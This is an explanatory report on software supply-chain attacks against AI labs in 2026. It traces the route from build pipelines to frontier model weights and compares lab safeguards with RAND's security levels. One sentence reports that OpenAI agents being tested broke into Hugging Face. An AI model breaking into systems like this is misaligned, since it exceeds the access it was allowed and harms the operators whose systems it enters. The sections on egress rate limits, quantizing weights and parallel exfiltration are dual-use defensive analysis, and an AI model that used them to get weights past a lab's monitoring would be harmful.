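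The names in the archive include Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models. CloudSEK (2026), another security company, worked from a separate dataset of about the same size and listed NVIDIA and X Corp, which belongs to the same corporate group as the AI company xAI. It stressed that a match is a reason for the company to investigate, not proof of a breach.

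The secrets in the archive count as leaked, but it is less certain whose they are. Hudson Rock gives the example of a record that had the email address of someone at SiriusXM, a radio company, but came from the servers of its subsidiary AdsWizz. An engineer might also have run the poisoned package in a personal project while using a work address. A record with NVIDIA's name on it might contain a key to an important system or only the password of a test database.

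Many of the files have no identifiable owner. Hudson Rock found passwords and cloud keys with no company email address, domain or server name beside them, so an AI lab's keys could be in the archive without the lab or the researchers knowing.

The archive also contained keys for AI providers' services, which let a thief use a model at the victim's expense but not download it. Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October 2026, and within about four and a half hours they were checking which of Amazon's AI models the stolen accounts could use (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*).

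### Why the public record favours some incidents

OpenAI and Mistral both had a practical reason to disclose their breaches. OpenAI needed Mac users to update their apps, and Mistral had to warn customers who might have installed its infected packages. A lab that lost only internal credentials could replace them without asking customers to do anything, so it might never mention the theft. If Google, Meta, xAI, Anthropic or Hugging Face has published nothing about a particular campaign, that is no evidence either way, because the company may have escaped, decided not to announce a minor incident, or failed to notice a breach.

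In a separate incident on 31 March, the day of the Axios attack, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its coding tool Claude Code on npm. The company called this "human error, not a security breach", according to Runtime's *When supply-chain attacks meet coding agents, look out*. The Hacker News (2026) warned that anyone who had installed or updated Claude Code through npm between 00:21 and 03:29 UTC that day might also have received the malicious version of Axios. That put Anthropic's customers at risk, but it doesn't show whether the malware ran inside Anthropic.

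AI companies have also had other kinds of intrusions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

The table compares the incidents by how close the attackers came to model weights, going by what the companies and researchers have disclosed.

| Incident | System reached | Material taken | Distance from weights, as far as disclosed |
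|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch demonstration, 2023 | The project's self-hosted runners | GitHub and AWS credentials, taken by researchers who reported the flaw | Could have altered a library that runs on training machines; nobody did |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | The project's release job and PyPI token | Users' computing power, to mine cryptocurrency | No lab's weights known to be involved |
| OpenAI, Axios, March 2026 | A workflow for signing Mac apps | Probably nothing; OpenAI treated the certificate as stolen | OpenAI found no evidence that its systems or intellectual property were compromised |
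| OpenAI, TanStack, May 2026 | Two employee devices and some internal source repositories | Limited credential material; signing keys affected | OpenAI found no evidence of access to production systems or intellectual property |
| Mistral, May 2026 | A developer's device and a codebase management system | Unspecified non-core data; attackers claim 5 GB of code | Mistral says its research environments and hosted services were not compromised |
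| Mercor, March 2026 | A supplier's systems | Contractors' personal data and, reportedly, information about the labs | Reportedly helped outsiders to use a restricted Anthropic model, but not to copy it |
| LiteLLM archive, March 2026 | CI/CD jobs linked to about 2,500 organisations | Cloud keys, AI service keys and other secrets | Unknown: many files have no identified owner |

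## How much of a lab's path to its weights runs through these services?

In 2026, attackers reached internal code at OpenAI and Mistral but, as far as either company has disclosed, no secret weights. How much further they had to go to reach those weights depends on how each lab connects its build services to the machines that hold its models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published accounts suggest that a key stolen from a build job would rarely be enough to download the weights. Attackers could get much closer by altering code that the lab then installs on the machines that hold the weights, because the programs that run a model have to read its weights. Neither account names the service that builds those programs.

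### From a code change to a running model

Suppose a lab changes its model server, the program that loads the weights and answers users' requests. The new code goes into a repository. A build job turns it into a container image, such as a Docker image, and stores the image in a registry. A deployment job then starts the new version on the cluster, a group of machines that one system manages together. On each machine, the server proves its identity to the weight store, receives the weights and keeps them in memory while it sends answers out over the network.

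| Step | What a breach would give the attacker | What would still protect the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Source repository | Code, any secrets left in it, and clues to where the weights are | Review of code changes; a separate login for the weight store |
| Build job | The job's secrets and control over what it builds | Limits on what those secrets open; tests and approvals before release |
| Package or container registry | A chance to swap a package or image for an altered one | Signature or hash checks when the cluster fetches it |
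| Deployment to the cluster | Control over which code runs there | Rules on what the cluster accepts; limits on what the new program may read |
| Identity that may read weights | Permission to request the files | A private network around the store; expiry of the permission |
| Weight store | The files | Encryption, if the keys are elsewhere; limits on outgoing data |
| Way out | A route for anything the attacker already holds | Monitoring that cuts the connection in time |

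The weights don't have to pass through the first four steps. Training produces them inside the cluster, and a build job can package the server without them. Their size would also make them awkward to put in a repository or an image. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, says a frontier model's weights take up terabytes.

Attackers can also steal weights from copies kept outside this path. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works on security for AI labs, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops. The co-lead expected labs to scale this back. Malware on such a laptop could copy the weights without touching a build service, and several of the breaches at CircleCI, Safe and OpenAI began on laptops.

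### Why altered code gets further than a stolen key

A thief who copies a cloud key from a build job and tries it from his own computer can read the weights only if the key has permission to read them and the weight store accepts connections from outside the lab. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes barriers at both points, as they stood in June 2024. The company connected its weight storage to its research environment through private links, which reduced the storage's exposure to the internet. Anyone who wanted access needed approval from more than one person, and the permission expired after a set time. OpenAI introduced its list of weight protections with "may include", so it did not promise that every copy had all of them.

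If the thief alters a package that goes into the model server, the lab's own pipeline builds the altered server, signs it and installs it inside the private network. The cluster gives it the same identity as every other model server, and the store sends it the weights. The thief has not stolen a key that the lab could revoke, and no employee has asked for access.

Approval rules for people may therefore do little against this attack. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation. But a cluster has to restart failed machines at any hour, so a model server presumably gets the weights without waiting for anyone's approval. Neither company explains how it authorises programs to access the weights.

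How close an attacker gets to a lab's weights depends largely on which program they alter. The OpenAI workflow that ran the malicious version of Axios in March 2026 was signing Mac apps, which run on customers' computers and contain no frontier weights. In 2023, two researchers showed that they could have published a tampered release of PyTorch, which might have run on the machines that train models.

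Even there, the altered code has to send the weights out. It could do other damage without sending much data, such as changing a model's behaviour or collecting more credentials.

### What the two labs do at the build step

OpenAI's infrastructure teams used CI/CD pipelines to build and test the research infrastructure. The company restricted who could create, open or start these pipelines, to protect the secrets available to the CI/CD service. It also restricted access to the machines that ran the jobs, and required several people to approve code before it entered the deployment branch.

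These rules would make it harder to plant a workflow as the Gheist attackers did, because one developer's token would no longer be enough. They would do less against an attack like the one on TanStack, where a maintainer's genuine merge started the release.

OpenAI also wrote its infrastructure settings as code, and its CI jobs enforced them with every change, usually several times a day. If an intruder altered a setting by hand, the next job would probably correct it, but an intruder who controlled the jobs might be able to change the settings everywhere. OpenAI did not specify whether these settings included the list of internet addresses its machines could contact, or the roles that could read the weights. If they did, an attacker could use the build pipeline to remove some of the barriers further along the path.

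Anthropic published its security measures in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its name for a set of stricter protections. For its most sensitive repositories, it required signed commits, extra reviews of some changes, and a designated team for critical parts of the code. Requiring signed commits would have rejected the commit that the tj-actions attackers disguised as a Renovate update. Anthropic also verified signatures in its build pipeline using the SLSA framework, but did not say which SLSA level it met.

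Anthropic described these repositories as "containing model weights and security infrastructure". Taken literally, this would put the weights at the first step of the path. Given the size of the weights, the company more likely meant the code that handles them, but the wording is ambiguous.

Anthropic blocked unapproved programs on employees' devices. It claimed only that this and its other device software would stop less sophisticated malware. A poisoned npm package might get past the block, because its script can run inside an approved program.

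Both companies acknowledged exceptions. OpenAI called them vital in some cases, with other controls to compensate. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps. An attacker needs only one exception in the right place, and outsiders cannot tell how many there were.

These accounts are also several model generations old. Anthropic later published a general risk report and a report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, both in February 2026, and both cover weight security. The sabotage report also lists monitoring of pull requests, which matters here because a model that writes code contributes at the start of the path to the weights. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) attributes more of that report's changes, including those to its appendix on weight security, to models' hacking abilities than to anything else.

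OpenAI has changed its research environment since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It wrote that it had immediately paused research-cluster runs in which its frontier models could execute code, and was raising the security standards for training and testing. SecurityWeek reported that any work running untrusted or model-generated code must now use stronger sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach. A newly released npm package is also untrusted code, but it is unclear whether the rule covers the packages that OpenAI builds into its own software.

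### How these measures compare with RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should stop. It also listed measures for each level, and the table below shows some that relate to builds and weights. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of its measures |
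|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack everyone at once | Check a program's reputation before using it |
| SL2 | Professionals who make untargeted or moderate efforts | Review suppliers' security; keep weights on servers only |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Hold suppliers to the lab's own standard; use as little outside code as possible near the weights |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Require SLSA Level 3 for all software; limit outgoing data in hardware |
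| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Accept software only from inside the lab or an extremely reliable source; isolate the network completely |

By this standard, a laptop that holds weights fails SL2. A lab that meets SL3 could not use a supplier with weaker security than its own, so the security of the build service would also matter. npm's attestations would not meet SL4, because they reach only SLSA's Build Level 2.

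Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. This is an outsider's estimate, and the labs haven't published their security measures in enough detail to confirm it. If a worm steals a lab's credentials, that does not necessarily show that the lab falls below SL3, because RAND designed its levels around theft of the weights.

Anthropic's ASL-3 has a similar name to RAND's SL3 but a somewhat narrower scope. It covers criminals, corporate spies and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes state programs that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Unlike SL3, it also excludes "sophisticated" insiders, a term that includes anyone who has access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

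The compromise of Axios shows how hard it is to classify an attack as targeted or untargeted. Google linked the attackers to North Korea, but they infected whoever downloaded the package, so the first stage would fall within ASL-3's scope. If they had then found an Anthropic machine among their victims and designed the next stage for that company, the attack would have moved out of scope. The exclusion means only that Anthropic did not claim ASL-3 would stop states, and it may still work to defend against them. OpenAI did not specify in its 2024 account which attackers its measures should stop, so it neither claimed to stop states nor excluded them.

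RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet reach SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft plan to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. The plan assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic and a former security chief of Google DeepMind contributed to it but do not necessarily endorse every requirement.

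The draft puts all of the lab's sensitive development on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the machines that read the weights sit in "weight enclaves", which accept only tested and signed code. An outside build service could not connect to this network, so an attacker could not use a stolen key from the internet or send commands to altered code.

But the lab would still need to bring in software. If hostile code entered before the software was signed, as at TanStack, the altered program would arrive with a valid signature. Thiergart and colleagues therefore also want a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, which should hold even if every other measure fails.

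### How long would 2 terabytes take to leave?

Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes. Copying them would take about 4.4 hours over a connection that carries 1 gigabit a second, or about 18.5 days at 10 megabits a second. The table compares the weights with the five gigabytes of code that TeamPCP claimed to have taken from Mistral, and with a 100-character credential.

| Outgoing limit | 2 TB of weights | 5 GB of source code | One credential |
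|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 40 seconds | Under a millisecond |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 67 minutes | Under a millisecond |

Because the weights are so large, a limit like this gives the lab time to notice the theft, but it only helps if somebody does notice. If the lab cut the connection after three days at the lower rate, the thief would have about 324 gigabytes, or 16% of the file, probably not enough to run the model.

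The same limit gives almost no protection to credentials and little to code. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a lab's methods are spread across source code, documents and conversations, and that a person can pass some of them on in a brief conversation. A thief who copied a lab's repositories could therefore learn how to train a similar model without accessing the weight store, but would still need the computing power to train it.

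Anthropic had limited the speed of outgoing data by May 2025 but called the limits preliminary. It expected the permitted rates to fall over time until a thief could hardly take the weights before being detected, which implies that they were still too high for that. It did not publish the rates. OpenAI's 2024 account describes an allowlist of internet destinations and does not mention a speed limit. If the list includes GitHub, hostile code might be able to upload data there, as the Nx malware did.

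A thief can also shorten the times in the table. Storing each number in the weights with 4 bits instead of 16 makes the file four times smaller, with some loss of quality, so sending it out at 10 megabits a second would take about 4.6 days. If the limit applied to each machine separately, code on 50 machines could send different parts at once and finish the full 16-bit file in under nine hours. The limit therefore has to cover the combined traffic of all the machines that can read the weights.

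A rate limit has to leave room for legitimate traffic. If a model is writing replies to 10,000 users at once, at 200 characters a second each, the text alone comes to 16 megabits a second, which exceeds the lower limit in the table. The lab would have to raise the limit or check replies separately from other traffic. RAND's experts argued heatedly over rate limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

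### Does deployment undo the separation?

There are good reasons to think the weights are well separated from build services. A build job doesn't need to read them, and the lab can give the weight store its own login, network and approval rules. An intruder who copied everything from a build service's store, as at CircleCI, might get keys to websites, databases and package registries but none that gave access to the weights. The known thefts from AI companies are consistent with this, although the accounts of how far the attackers got come from the companies themselves.

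The case against starts from the fact that labs sell access to their models. OpenAI argued in 2024 that a model has to be online to be useful and that this exposes it to attack, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*. A server that answers the public must be able to read the weights and exchange data with the internet, and the lab updates that server through a pipeline. The strictest proposals don't solve this problem, because the SL5 draft's isolated network is for development, training and internal use, and RAND exempts weights in public use from complete isolation.

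The pipeline can also make several layers of security depend on one system. RAND wants four independent layers at SL4. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each, and the layers are independent, he gets past all four once in 10,000 attempts on average (0.1⁴). But if one deployment pipeline can switch off three of them, he only has to take over the pipeline and get past the fourth layer. With a 10% chance at each, he would succeed once in 100 attempts.

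A lab can reduce this risk by managing the outgoing limits and the weight store's permissions through a separate system, with different administrators and no shared credentials. Engineers would then have to coordinate two systems whenever a new model needed different settings. The lab could also use a small, rarely changed program to read the weights, so that updated code elsewhere in the model server never has permission to read them. At SL3, RAND similarly recommends that only simple, well-established code have access to the weights.

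Confidential computing may eventually help more. It keeps data encrypted until it is inside protected hardware, so altered software elsewhere on the machine cannot read it. OpenAI's *Reimagining Secure Infrastructure for Advanced AI* proposed this for AI chips in May 2024, and RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was a good next step, though not yet ready for everyday use. In 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in current chips and warned that an attacker might get data out by combining permitted operations that are each harmless alone. Hostile code that a lab had signed and approved for the chip would also remain a problem.

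Deployment probably does reconnect these services to the weights, but only through the software that runs beside the weights. An attacker who breaches the service that builds a lab's website or Mac app should still be far from the weights, while one who breaches the pipeline that updates model servers could face only the limits on outgoing data.

### Documented, inferred and unknown

| Statement | Status | Basis |
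|---|---|---|
| OpenAI used GitHub Actions in signing its Mac apps | Documented, 2026 | OpenAI's notice about Axios |
| OpenAI's CI/CD pipelines configured its research infrastructure and had access to secrets | Documented, 2024 | OpenAI's own account |
| Anthropic required a second person to authorise an employee's access to weights | Documented, 2025 | Anthropic's own account |
| Model servers read weights without a person's approval each time | Inferred | Clusters have to restart machines automatically |
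| Altered code in a model server could read the weights | Inferred | The server has to load them |
| An outside service builds the labs' model servers | Unknown | Neither account names a service |
| A build or test job at some lab can read real weights | Unknown | A lab might test a new server with a real model |
| Current outgoing limits would stop a thief | Unknown | Neither lab has published its rates |

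The documented statements come from the labs themselves. OpenAI had an outside consultancy test its research environment, and Anthropic used outside auditors and testers, but neither lab's account includes the testers' findings.

Other sources name products that labs use, but they are weak evidence about the path. Cisco (2026), which owns the company behind the networking software Cilium, advertises OpenAI as a user. Cilium can control which programs in a cluster may communicate, but we can't tell from a customer story how OpenAI has configured it or whether it protects the weights. In a job advertisement for a *Software Engineer, Infrastructure Security*, OpenAI asks for experience with the clouds of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and with OIDC. The company may have moved beyond the Microsoft-only research environment it described in 2024, in which case its weights might now be behind several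 sets of controls. The advertisement could equally describe systems unrelated to weights, or skills that OpenAI would like an engineer to have.
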